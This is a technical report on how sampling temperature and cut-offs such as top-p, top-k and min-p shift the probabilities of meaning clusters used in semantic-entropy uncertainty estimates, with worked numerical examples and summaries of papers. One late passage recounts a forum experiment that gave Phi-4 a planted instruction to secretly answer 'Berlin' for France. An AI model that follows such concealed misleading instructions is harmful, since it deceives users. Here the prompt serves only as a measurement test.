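# How sampling temperature and decoding settings change the probabilities of a language model's answers, grouped by meaning

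## What is the probability of a meaning, and which settings go into it?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure, the sampler, picks one. The pick is usually random, so the same question can get different answers. To measure a model's uncertainty, researchers ask the same question many times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and treat each group's share of the answers as the probability of that meaning. Some interpret this probability as the model's credence, or degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the share also depends on the sampler's settings, and researchers have not agreed on which settings to use.

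### From ten answers to a share

Sotorasib is a cancer drug that targets KRAS G12C. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) report in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" sometimes answers correctly and sometimes wrongly answers KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. Suppose we sample ten answers, and seven name G12C in various wordings while three name G12D. A program that compares strings might find eight different answers, but there are only two meanings, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3. Each group is a meaning cluster, which is a set of generated answers to a given question that say the same thing.

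Grouping answers by meaning requires a rule for when two answers mean the same thing. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping two answers together if each logically implies the other. They checked this with DeBERTa-large, a small language model that classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Their program puts the question in front of each answer, since the bare word "Paris" implies nothing, and compares each new answer with one member of every existing cluster. The answer joins a cluster if the classifier finds entailment in both directions, and starts a new cluster if it matches none. On 300 hand-labelled samples from each of two question sets, the classifier was right about 93% and 95% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues later kept the rule but mostly used GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to check for entailment.

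Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, instead use a second language model to extract a short standard answer from each long one ("Paris" from "The capital of France is Paris") and group the results. For some mathematical answers, they need only pattern matching.

Both methods involve judgement about what counts as the same answer. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from the Oxford group behind the two entailment papers, describes a case where the system merged "brain" with "central nervous system", although the question was which of the two encephalitis inflames. In a case of the opposite error, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and answered sometimes "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998", which the clustering split into two meanings.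 Kuhn and colleagues add that an imperfect classifier can match A with B and B with C but not A with C, in which case the clusters depend on the order of comparison. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words more common, many answers were nonsense, and the classifier was right in only 61% of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

### The exact quantity and two ways to estimate it

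The share of 0.7 is an estimate of something. Given a question $x$, a model assigns a probability to every possible string $s$, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The cluster probability adds these up over all the strings in a cluster $c$:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ are the tokens before it. In a toy example from Kuhn and colleagues, the answers to "What is the capital of France?" are "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The Paris cluster has probability 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, because there are far too many ways of saying "Paris".

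The simplest estimate of a cluster's probability is the share of samples that fall in it. This requires only the text of the answers, so it works on commercial services that hide their token probabilities. As the number of samples grows, the share converges on the cluster probability under the settings used. With only ten samples and a cluster probability of 0.7, the standard error of the share is about 0.14. Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 samples per question, which reduces the error to about 0.06.

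The other common estimate uses the token probabilities. It replaces the probability of each sampled string with its length-normalised likelihood, $P(s \mid x)^{1/|s|}$, where $|s|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it keeps long answers from getting almost no weight. The estimate adds these values within each cluster and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

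The result is not, in general, an estimate of the cluster probability. Suppose a model has two possible answers with different meanings, each with probability 0.5. One is a single token, and the other has four tokens, the first with probability 0.5 and the rest with probability 1. The length-normalised likelihoods are 0.5 and $0.5^{1/4} \approx 0.84$, so if both answers turn up equally often, the clusters get 0.37 and 0.63. Drawing more samples does not correct this. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that length normalisation has little theoretical backing, but they use it because it has worked in practice. They also find that counting samples detects errors about as well.

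Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) test both estimates and five new ones in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. They observe that the field has no agreed definition of a distribution over meanings. Throughout this report, "cluster probability" means the exact sum, and counting is its natural estimate.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

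A language model's direct output at each step is a list of scores, one per token, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total. Temperature, written $T$, enters just before that. For a token with score $z_i$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 1$. The distribution sharpens to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$, and flattens to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

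Other settings remove tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales what remains. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. With the three tokens above at $T = 1$, a top-p of 0.9 removes the third token, because the first two add up to 0.91, and rescaling raises those two to 0.73 and 0.27. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, point out that top-k doesn't control how much of the total probability is kept. A single token may hold 99% of it, while on a flat distribution the top $k$ tokens hold only $k$ divided by the size of the vocabulary. Top-p fixes the minimum share and lets the number of tokens vary.

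All such choices are decoding settings. The raw distribution is the one with $T = 1$ and nothing cut off.

### Three measures

Semantic entropy condenses the cluster probabilities for a question into one number:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x)$$

The entropy over meanings is zero when a single meaning has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. In the toy case of Paris and London, the entropy is 0.94 over the three strings but 0.33 over the two meanings, which fits a model that varies its wording far more than its answer. According to OATML, the group's 2023 paper estimated this entropy by averaging log probabilities, while its 2024 paper weighted each one by its probability and got much better results.

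A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right at that confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues use the probability of the largest cluster as the confidence. Among questions where that probability is 0.7, the answer in a calibrated model's largest cluster is right 70% of the time. If it is right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident on those questions.

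AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, which is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.3. Three of the four right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over strings, across 30 combinations of model and task.

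AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered. Squaring all four confidences in the example would turn 0.6 into 0.36 but leave the AUROC at 0.75, so a high AUROC cannot show that a confidence of 0.6 should be read as a credence of 0.6. Measuring calibration tests this more directly, but much of the early work measured only discrimination, which Lamb and colleagues criticise. Kuhn and colleagues measured only discrimination because they thought scoring calibration required the total probability of every way of giving the correct answer, which they considered intractable. Nakkiran and colleagues avoid computing that total by counting samples.

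### The missing subscript

The probability of a cluster is a sum of products of next-token probabilities, and these depend on the decoding setting. It should therefore be written $P_d(c \mid x)$, where $d$ is the decoding setting, but the equations in the two founding papers omit the subscript.

The omission matters even in the simplest case. Suppose the Sotorasib answers differ only in the last letter, where the raw distribution gives C a probability of 0.7 and D 0.3. With the same question and network, the G12C cluster has probability 0.84 at a temperature of 0.5, 0.60 at a temperature of 2, and 1 under greedy decoding. Herbold and Lemmerich make the stronger claim that choosing a temperature effectively means using a different language model.

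The two papers that established the method used different temperatures. Kuhn and colleagues chose 0.5 because it gave the best AUROC, and left top-p and top-k to future work. Their method, as described, requires samples from $P(s \mid x)$. Sampling at 0.5 sharpens the raw distribution, so either $P$ already includes the temperature or the samples don't meet the requirement. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1.0, so Lamb and colleagues treat 0.5 and 1.0 as the two standard baselines.

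Farquhar and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, so unlikely tokens could not appear and the samples did not follow the model's raw distribution. They did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details, but they were describing how well it detects errors, and how far the cluster probabilities moved remains unclear. They took the answer they marked as right or wrong from a separate sample at a temperature of 0.1, so the confidence and the answer came from different settings.

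Later papers also use different settings. The main experiments in *Generating with Confidence* (2023) used the software's defaults, which were a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 1 for every model except LLaMA 2, which had a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. Differences between LLaMA 2 and the other models in that paper may therefore partly reflect the settings. Nakkiran and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1. In *Monte Carlo Temperature* (2025), Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues found no single temperature that worked best across models and datasets, so they drew each of five answers at a different temperature, from 0.1 to 1.0. The share of those answers with a given meaning estimates its probability under a mixture of five distributions.

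The likelihood-based estimate can depend on decoding settings at two points, because the strings are sampled under one setting and may be scored with probabilities computed under another. Herbold and Lemmerich note that the interaction between the two settings is poorly understood.

If these numbers were used only to flag doubtful answers, their dependence on the settings would matter little, because a user could pick whichever settings flag those answers best. But Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as estimating the model's uncertainty over the meaning of its answer, which implies a fact about the model that doesn't change when a user changes the settings. Anyone who holds this view needs to explain which settings reveal that fact.

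Here, a setting is privileged if there is a reason other than convenience to treat the probabilities it gives to clusters of answers with the same meaning as the model's credences. Being a software library's default is not such a reason, and neither is having the best AUROC, because AUROC depends only on ranking and many different sets of probabilities produce the same ranking. The candidates are temperature 1 on the raw distribution, a truncated distribution, a temperature fitted to correct answers, and the settings of the deployed system. The opposing view is that, under any of these settings, a cluster's probability describes the sampler as much as the model.

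## How does temperature change the probability of a meaning?

Temperature acts on one token at a time, but a cluster's probability is the sum of the probabilities of whole strings. This difference doesn't matter when every possible answer is a single token with its own meaning, and the effect of temperature is then easy to follow. The effect is harder to follow when a meaning has several phrasings, and harder still when an answer takes several tokens.

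### One choice between tokens

Suppose a model answers a question with either "Yes" or "No", and the raw distribution gives "Yes" a probability of 0.80. The difference between the two tokens' scores is their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Dividing the scores by $T$ therefore divides the log-odds by $T$:

$$\ln\frac{p_T(\text{Yes})}{p_T(\text{No})} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20}$$

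At temperature $T$, the odds of 4 to 1 become $4^{1/T}$ to 1. At $T = 0.5$ the odds are 16 to 1, and "Yes" has probability 0.94. At $T = 2$ they are 2 to 1, and "Yes" has probability 0.67. "Yes" is more likely at every temperature, but its lead shrinks as the temperature rises.

For any number of tokens, dividing the scores by $T$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This is called tempering the probabilities.

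For a single choice like this, temperature behaves as users expect. Changing it never changes the order of the options. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives a short proof that as the temperature rises, the entropy never falls and the probability of the top option never rises. The paper also recalls an older geometric result that applies when the original distribution has a single most probable option. Of all distributions with a given entropy, the tempered one is then the closest to the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another).

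None of this carries over to clusters.

### When a meaning has several phrasings

Let answer A have one phrasing with probability 0.4, and answer B three phrasings with 0.2 each, all of them single tokens. B leads by 0.6 to 0.4. Tempering acts on the four phrasings separately, and since A's phrasing is twice as probable as each of B's, A's share is

$$P_T(A) = \frac{0.4^{1/T}}{0.4^{1/T} + 3 \times 0.2^{1/T}} = \frac{2^{1/T}}{2^{1/T} + 3}$$

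The probability of A is 0.40 at $T = 1$ but $4/7 \approx 0.57$ at $T = 0.5$. The two meanings are equally probable where $2^{1/T} = 3$, at a temperature of about 0.63, and A is more probable below that. The ranking of individual tokens doesn't change, and A's phrasing is always the most probable. B becomes less probable than A at low temperatures because its probability is split among three phrasings, each less probable than A's.

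A small formula separates the two effects. If a cluster has total probability $P$, spread evenly over $n$ phrasings, its weight before rescaling is

$$n\left(\frac{P}{n}\right)^{1/T} = P^{1/T} \times n^{\,1 - 1/T}$$

The first factor is the weight an answer would get if we tempered the meanings themselves. The second depends only on the number of phrasings. Its exponent is negative below $T = 1$, so having many phrasings lowers an answer's weight there and raises it above $T = 1$. In the example at $T = 0.5$, A's weight is $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B's is $0.6^2/3 = 0.12$. When the phrasings are not equally probable, the same formula holds with an effective number of phrasings in place of $n$.

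A low temperature favours answers with a fixed wording. A name or a date usually has one, but "I don't know" can be phrased in dozens of ways. If a model at temperature 1 gives a total probability of 0.6 to various forms of "I don't know" and 0.4 to a single wrong name, lowering the temperature can make the wrong name more probable than all those forms combined.

Lowering the temperature can also raise semantic entropy. As the temperature falls from 1 to 0.63, the entropy over the four phrasings drops from 1.33 to 1.24, as it must. But the entropy over the two meanings rises from 0.67 to 0.69, its maximum, because the probabilities of the two answers move closer to equal.

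At extreme temperatures, the cluster probabilities depend little on the raw ones. As $T$ approaches zero, the most likely phrasing gets all the probability, so B gets none, even though it is the more likely meaning under the raw probabilities. As $T$ grows, all phrasings approach equal probability, so a cluster's probability approaches its share of the phrasings, which is one in four for A.

Even that count is idealised for a real vocabulary. At a very high temperature, every token has a probability of about $1/V$, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, so a phrasing of $k$ tokens has a probability of about $V^{-k}$. A one-token phrasing is then about $V$ times as probable as a two-token phrasing, and $V$ is typically in the tens of thousands or more. Most of the probability goes to strings that don't answer the question. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) explain in *Improving Diversity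 in Language Models* that grammar and sense rule out most tokens in most contexts, but the softmax function gives every token some probability, and raising the temperature moves probability towards the unacceptable ones. In a simplified case that they solve exactly, the model's coverage of acceptable text commonly rises with temperature at first, then falls below its level at $T = 1$. Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2026), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, found that text from Pythia, a small model with 160 million parameters, was repetitive at low temperatures and incomprehensible at high ones, with the change near $T = 1$.

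### Three ways to temper a longer answer

Most answers have more than one token, and for these, "applying a temperature" can mean three things. Token-level tempering, which standard samplers use, raises the next-token probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales them at every step. String-level tempering raises the probability of each complete string to the power $1/T$ and rescales once, over all strings. Meaning-level tempering first adds up the probabilities of the strings in each meaning cluster, then raises these totals to the power $1/T$ and rescales them.

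Take a model that begins every answer with an interjection. When asked for a capital city, it starts with "Hmm" with probability 0.6 or "Aha" with 0.4. After "Hmm" it names Berlin with probability 0.5, Bonn with 0.3 and Paris with 0.2. After "Aha" it always names Paris. The four possible strings have these raw probabilities:

- "Hmm, Berlin": 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
- "Hmm, Bonn": 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18
- "Hmm, Paris": 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
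- "Aha, Paris": 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

Paris has a cluster probability of 0.12 + 0.40 = 0.52. Now set $T = 0.5$, so that tempering means squaring.

At the token level, the interjections have weights of 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to 0.69 for "Hmm" and 0.31 for "Aha". After "Hmm", the cities have weights of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so Paris has a probability of 0.04/0.38 = 0.11. The total probability of Paris is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.11 = 0.38, and Berlin becomes the most probable answer at 0.46.

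At the string level, the four squared probabilities are 0.0900, 0.0324, 0.0144 and 0.1600, which sum to 0.2968. The two Paris strings contribute 0.1744 of this, so the probability of Paris is 0.1744/0.2968, or about 0.59.

To apply the temperature to meanings, we square the probability of each one. Paris goes from 0.52 to 0.2704, Berlin from 0.30 to 0.0900 and Bonn from 0.18 to 0.0324. We then divide by the sum of the squares, 0.3928, which gives Paris a probability of 0.69.

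The same temperature has thus moved Paris down from 0.52 in one case and up in the other two. The gap widens at lower temperatures, and the order reverses above $T = 1$:

| Temperature | Paris, token-level | Paris, string-level | Paris, meaning-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
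| very high | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The cause is easiest to see at $T = 0.5$, where tempering squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The square of a probability is the chance that two independent draws both give that result. Suppose we ask the model the question twice at $T = 1$. Meaning-level tempering is equivalent to keeping the pair only if both answers name the same city, which happens about 39% of the time, and 69% of the kept pairs name Paris. String-level tempering keeps only pairs that match word for word. About 30% do, and 59% of those name Paris.

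Token-level tempering corresponds to a different procedure, in which we draw two interjections, repeating until they match, and keep the match. We then draw two cities to follow it, again repeating until they match. Two draws agree on "Hmm" more often than on "Aha", so we usually keep "Hmm". Pairs that start with "Hmm" then agree on a city only 38% of the time, while pairs that start with "Aha" always agree. When the cities differ, the string-level rule discards the whole pair, including its "Hmm", whereas the token-level rule keeps the "Hmm" and redraws only the cities until they match.

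In symbols, the token-level probability of a string $s$ is

$$p_T^{\text{token}}(s) = \frac{p(s)^{1/T}}{\prod_i Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_v p(v \mid s_{<i})^{1/T}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The string-level formula has the same numerator but a single divisor shared by all strings. The token-level divisors depend on the path. Here $Z$ for the second token is 0.38 after "Hmm" and 1 after "Aha", so token-level tempering multiplies every "Hmm" string by 1/0.38, or about 2.6, relative to the "Aha" string. Below $T = 1$, it therefore favours openings that leave the rest of the answer undecided.

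In *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) study an artificial language whose next-token probabilities they can compute exactly. They note that token-level tempering generally gives a different distribution from string-level tempering even in this language. The difference is therefore not a symptom of a badly trained model.

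### String-level tempering in real models

Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call the token-level method myopic. In their example, a model chooses between the actions "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3, and gives irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature at the token level to remove the irrelevant answers also removes "close door", because the other two actions share the first token "tap", which has probability 0.6. At the string level, lowering the temperature brings the probability of each of the three actions close to one third. Shih and colleagues also point out that greedy decoding, the zero-temperature limit at the token level, need not produce the model's most probable string. In the interjection example, it gives "Hmm, Berlin", which has a raw probability of 0.30, although "Aha, Paris" has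 0.40.

String-level tempering is hard to compute because its single divisor is a sum over every possible string. Shih and colleagues avoid computing this sum by fine-tuning the model on text in which each example is weighted in proportion to $p(s)^{1/T - 1}$. Ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model then approximates string-level tempering of the original. On a multiple-choice test of analogies, this raised GPT-2's accuracy by 10% over token-level tempering.

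Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, change the sampler and leave the model unchanged. They aim to sample from the power distribution, which is proportional to $p(s)^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1/T$, this is string-level tempering. They call it a common misconception that low-temperature sampling already does this, and their proof compares the weight that each method gives to the next token. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete string that can follow from a token to the power $\alpha$ and then adds the results, while low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and raises the total to the power $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 2$, the power distribution gives "Hmm" a weight of $0.30^2 + 0.18^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.137$, while low-temperature sampling gives it $0.60^2 = 0.36$. "Aha" has only one continuation, so both methods give it 0.16. "Aha" therefore gets more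 weight than "Hmm" under the power distribution but less under low-temperature sampling.

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which doesn't require knowing the distribution's divisor. The sampler generates a draft, picks a random position, and regenerates everything from there on. It then accepts or rejects the new version. The probability of acceptance depends on how the two versions compare under $p(s)^\alpha$, corrected for how likely the model is to propose each. The sampler extends the text in blocks of 192 tokens and attempts ten such revisions after adding each block. It generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

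Power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ had a large effect on accuracy. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with power sampling. On the programming tasks of HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct scored 21.3%, 58.5% and 73.2% with the same three methods. Low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling in one of the twelve comparisons, a test of general helpfulness. These results don't show whether any of the resulting probabilities are calibrated, but they do show that the gap between token-level and string-level tempering is large enough to matter in real models.

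The difference between lowering the temperature and sampling from the power distribution may matter most in reasoning, where an early token can commit the model to an approach. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model that can answer "what is 2 + 2" by guessing or by planning first. At a temperature of 0.25, the sampler overwhelmingly picks the guess, because it is the likelier first step. The power distribution with $\alpha = 4$ favours planning, which leads to the right answer with probability 0.95.

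### Tempering answers instead of strings

String-level tempering still differs from tempering meanings, because it penalises an answer for having several phrasings, as in the single-token example. With reasoning models, "phrasings" include every different derivation of the same result. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, attribute practical failures of power sampling to this penalty. When three moderately likely derivations reach the right answer and one very likely derivation reaches a wrong one, the right answer can be more probable than the wrong one in the raw distribution but less probable after sharpening.

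They tested three models with between 4 and 9 billion parameters on three benchmarks, drawing eight solutions per problem and taking the answer with the most support. They compared equal votes with votes weighted to imitate a power distribution with $\alpha = 4$. The weighting lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. In the worst case, the Nemotron-4B model on mathematical problems, the score fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% for a single sample. They also measured the probabilities directly for one representative combination. Sharpening raised the average probability of a correct solution from 0.433 to 0.464, but the leading wrong answers gained more, so the correct answer's average margin over its strongest rival fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

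Eight is a small sample for such weights. With $\alpha = 4$, each solution's vote is proportional to the cube of its probability, so one long solution that happens to be more probable than the rest can receive nearly all the weight. Some of the damage may therefore come from the small sample rather than the power distribution itself.

Yang and colleagues draw attention to a second effect, which bears on any attempt to compare questions at a common temperature. For $\alpha$ close to 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sharpened and the original distribution is approximately

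$$\frac{(\alpha - 1)^2}{2}\,\operatorname{Var}[\ln p(s)]$$

where the variance is over strings drawn from the model. If all the likely strings for a question have similar probabilities, sharpening changes little. If their probabilities differ widely, the same exponent can make the distribution collapse onto a few strings. One temperature thus amounts to a mild adjustment on one question and a drastic one on another.

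In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) apply temperature to the probabilities of answers. A reasoning model outputs a reasoning trace $z$ followed by an answer $a$, so they define the probability of an answer as a sum over all traces, $m(a) = \sum_z p(z, a)$. They then sharpen this distribution by raising $m(a)$ to the power $\alpha$. As $\alpha$ grows, which corresponds to $T$ approaching zero, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest $m(a)$, which is also the answer that a majority vote over many samples selects.

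If $\alpha$ is a whole number $K$, the target generalises the case of matching pairs to $K$ independent reasoning traces. It is the distribution of the answer given that all $K$ traces lead to the same one. Arzhantsev and colleagues generate the traces in parallel and write a single answer token by token, multiplying the probabilities of each possible next token given each of the $K$ traces. This avoids waiting for $K$ complete outputs to agree, but it is an approximation because it again rescales the probabilities at every token of the answer. The paper discusses a correction that needs more computation.

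On the 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 80.6% with ordinary sampling, 76.2% with power sampling, about 90.5% with answer-level sharpening and 92.0% with a majority vote over 32 samples. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Qwen3-8B scored 29.6% with ordinary sampling, 30.9% with a majority vote and about 34.5% with answer-level sharpening. Voting works less well there because two correct programs are rarely identical.

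That last result also shows how the method differs from meaning-level tempering. Arzhantsev and colleagues add up the probabilities of all traces that lead to the same answer string, so two programs that do the same thing but are written differently still count as separate answers. The difference is slight when the answer is a number at the end of a calculation, but one would still need to group free-prose answers by meaning before tempering them.

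### When cooling makes the answer less predictable

Lowering the temperature makes the choice of a single token more deterministic, but it can make the meaning of the answer harder to guess. This happens in the interjection example under ordinary token-level tempering. At $T = 1$ the leading answer is Paris, with probability 0.52. As the temperature falls, the probability of Paris falls and that of Berlin rises, until both are about 0.41 near $T = 0.57$. Below that temperature Berlin leads, and its probability reaches 0.72 at $T = 0.25$ and approaches 1 as $T$ approaches 0. The probability of the leading answer therefore falls from 0.52 to about 0.41 before it rises.

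The same can happen to the entropy over strings, without any grouping by meaning. Mattei and Loureiro construct a language with two tokens and strings of length two. The first token is chosen with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. After the likelier token, the second is nearly a coin flip, and after the other it is almost certain. Lowering the temperature makes the likelier first token more probable, and so favours the strings whose second token is more uncertain. In this example, the entropy falls from 1.07 at $T = 1$ to 1.05 near $T = 0.57$, rises to 1.08 near $T = 0.1$, and then falls to zero. The effect is small, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open how much it matters in real language models.

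A forum post describes an informal experiment that looked for such a dip in a real model. The post defines "coalescence" as the probability that a randomly drawn answer belongs to the most probable cluster, the quantity Nakkiran and colleagues use as a model's confidence. It calls a model "robustly coalescent" on a prompt if this probability never rises as the temperature goes up. The author tested Microsoft's Phi-4 with adversarial instructions. They told the model that users who say "France" almost always mean Germany, that it should not mention this, and that it should begin every reply with a random one-word interjection. The author then asked for the capital of France in exactly one word.

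The author drew 100 answers at each temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, and grouped them by the first city named. The answer was Berlin at zero, but Paris was the most common answer at about 0.2. A limit of ten tokens had cut some replies short, so the author repeated the test with a higher limit, twice as many temperatures and twice as many answers at each. This time Berlin was the most common answer at every temperature. As the temperature rose, Berlin's share fell from its peak at zero to a low near $T = 0.25$, then rose to a second, broader peak around $T = 1$, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 made the answer less predictable.

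Unlike in the worked example, the leading answer never changed. Its share could dip without another answer overtaking it if the most probable interjection led to Berlin, the next most probable led to Paris, and the many rarer ones led to Berlin again. The post doesn't establish whether this happened, because the author had not yet traced the token probabilities as planned. With 200 answers per temperature, each share has a standard error of up to 0.035, which explains some of the jaggedness the author noticed but probably not a broad dip and recovery. The prompt is a more serious limitation because it forces a random first word and plants a conflict between two answers, which are close to the conditions needed to produce the effect. The experiment therefore shows that a real model can behave this way, but not how often one does on ordinary questions.

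### Working back to another temperature

Because temperature acts on tokens rather than directly on meanings, a reader can't convert the shares of meanings measured at one temperature into shares at another, which makes the choice of setting matter more. In the interjection example at $T = 0.5$, the shares are 0.46 for Berlin, 0.38 for Paris and 0.16 for Bonn. Taking square roots to undo the squaring and then rescaling gives Paris 0.36, which is further from its raw value of 0.52 than 0.38 is. The conversion fails because other models with different raw probabilities could produce the same three shares.

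Someone who has the token probabilities as well as the text can correct the shares by weighting each sampled string by its raw probability divided by its probability at the temperature used. With enough samples, the corrected shares converge on the raw cluster probabilities. "Hmm, Berlin" would get a weight of 0.30/0.46 ≈ 0.66, and "Hmm, Paris" a weight of 0.12/0.073 ≈ 1.65. The correction becomes unreliable at low temperatures, because the strings that need the largest weights are rarely sampled, and it cannot recover strings that a cut-off has removed.

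## What do cut-offs such as top-p remove, and can it be recovered?

Truncation methods such as top-p, top-k and min-p set the probability of some tokens to zero, so any answer that needs one of those tokens can never appear, however many samples we draw. Temperature, by contrast, changes the probability of every string but leaves each one possible.

### Three cut-offs on one question

Suppose a model answers a question with one of eleven tokens. One token, with probability 0.5, means answer A. The other ten, with probability 0.05 each, all mean answer B. In the raw distribution, both answers have a cluster probability of 0.5.

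Top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps the most probable tokens, in order, until their total probability reaches 0.9. A contributes 0.5, and eight of B's tokens contribute the other 0.4. Top-p removes B's last two tokens, although they are as probable as the eight it keeps. After rescaling, B's share is 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44.

Top-k with $k = 5$ keeps A and four of B's tokens. B's share is 0.2/0.7 = 0.29.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the highest token probability, then rescales the rest. Here, a fraction of 0.2 gives a threshold of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. All ten of B's tokens fall below it, so B's share is 0. Nguyen and colleagues recommend fractions of 0.05 to 0.1 for ordinary use, which would keep all of B's tokens in this example. But if B's probability were spread over twenty tokens instead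 of ten, a fraction of 0.1 would remove them all.

All three rules compare the probabilities of single tokens, not the total probability of each meaning. Cut-offs therefore penalise meanings with many phrasings, as low temperatures do, and can reverse the order of two answers. If answer A has one token with probability 0.3 and answer B has ten tokens with probability 0.07 each, B is more likely, by 0.70 to 0.30. Top-k with $k = 5$ keeps only four of B's tokens, which makes A more likely, by 0.52 to 0.48.

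The sampler applies the cut-off at every token, so the losses compound in longer answers. A top-p of 0.9 removes at most a tenth of the probability at each step, but over 20 tokens the surviving strings may hold as little as $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$ of the raw probability. The rescaling also differs from step to step, and in the worst case it can change the ratio between the probabilities of two surviving 20-token strings by a factor of about 8.

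### Temperature before or after the cut-off

A sampler that uses both a temperature and a cut-off has to apply one of them first. For top-k the order makes no difference, because temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens. Top-p and min-p look at the probabilities themselves, which temperature does change. In the example with one token for A and ten for B, B's share comes out as follows:

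| Cut-off | Order | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Top-p 0.9 | temperature first | 0 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Top-p 0.9 | cut-off first | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Top-k 5 | either | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| Min-p 0.2 | temperature first | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Min-p 0.2 | cut-off first | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the cut-off and the temperature matters most for min-p. If the cut-off comes first, it removes B, and no temperature can restore it. If the temperature comes first, B's share stays at 0 until $T$ reaches about 1.43, where each of B's tokens becomes a fifth as probable as A's. All ten tokens then return at once, and B's share jumps to 0.67. A small change in temperature can therefore change a cluster's probability abruptly.

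Software packages differ in whether they apply the temperature or the cut-off first. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (Roush, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three widely used packages (Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang) apply the temperature first by default, while llama.cpp applies the cut-off first. The same temperature and min-p can therefore produce two different distributions, so a paper that reports only those numbers doesn't fully specify its sampler.

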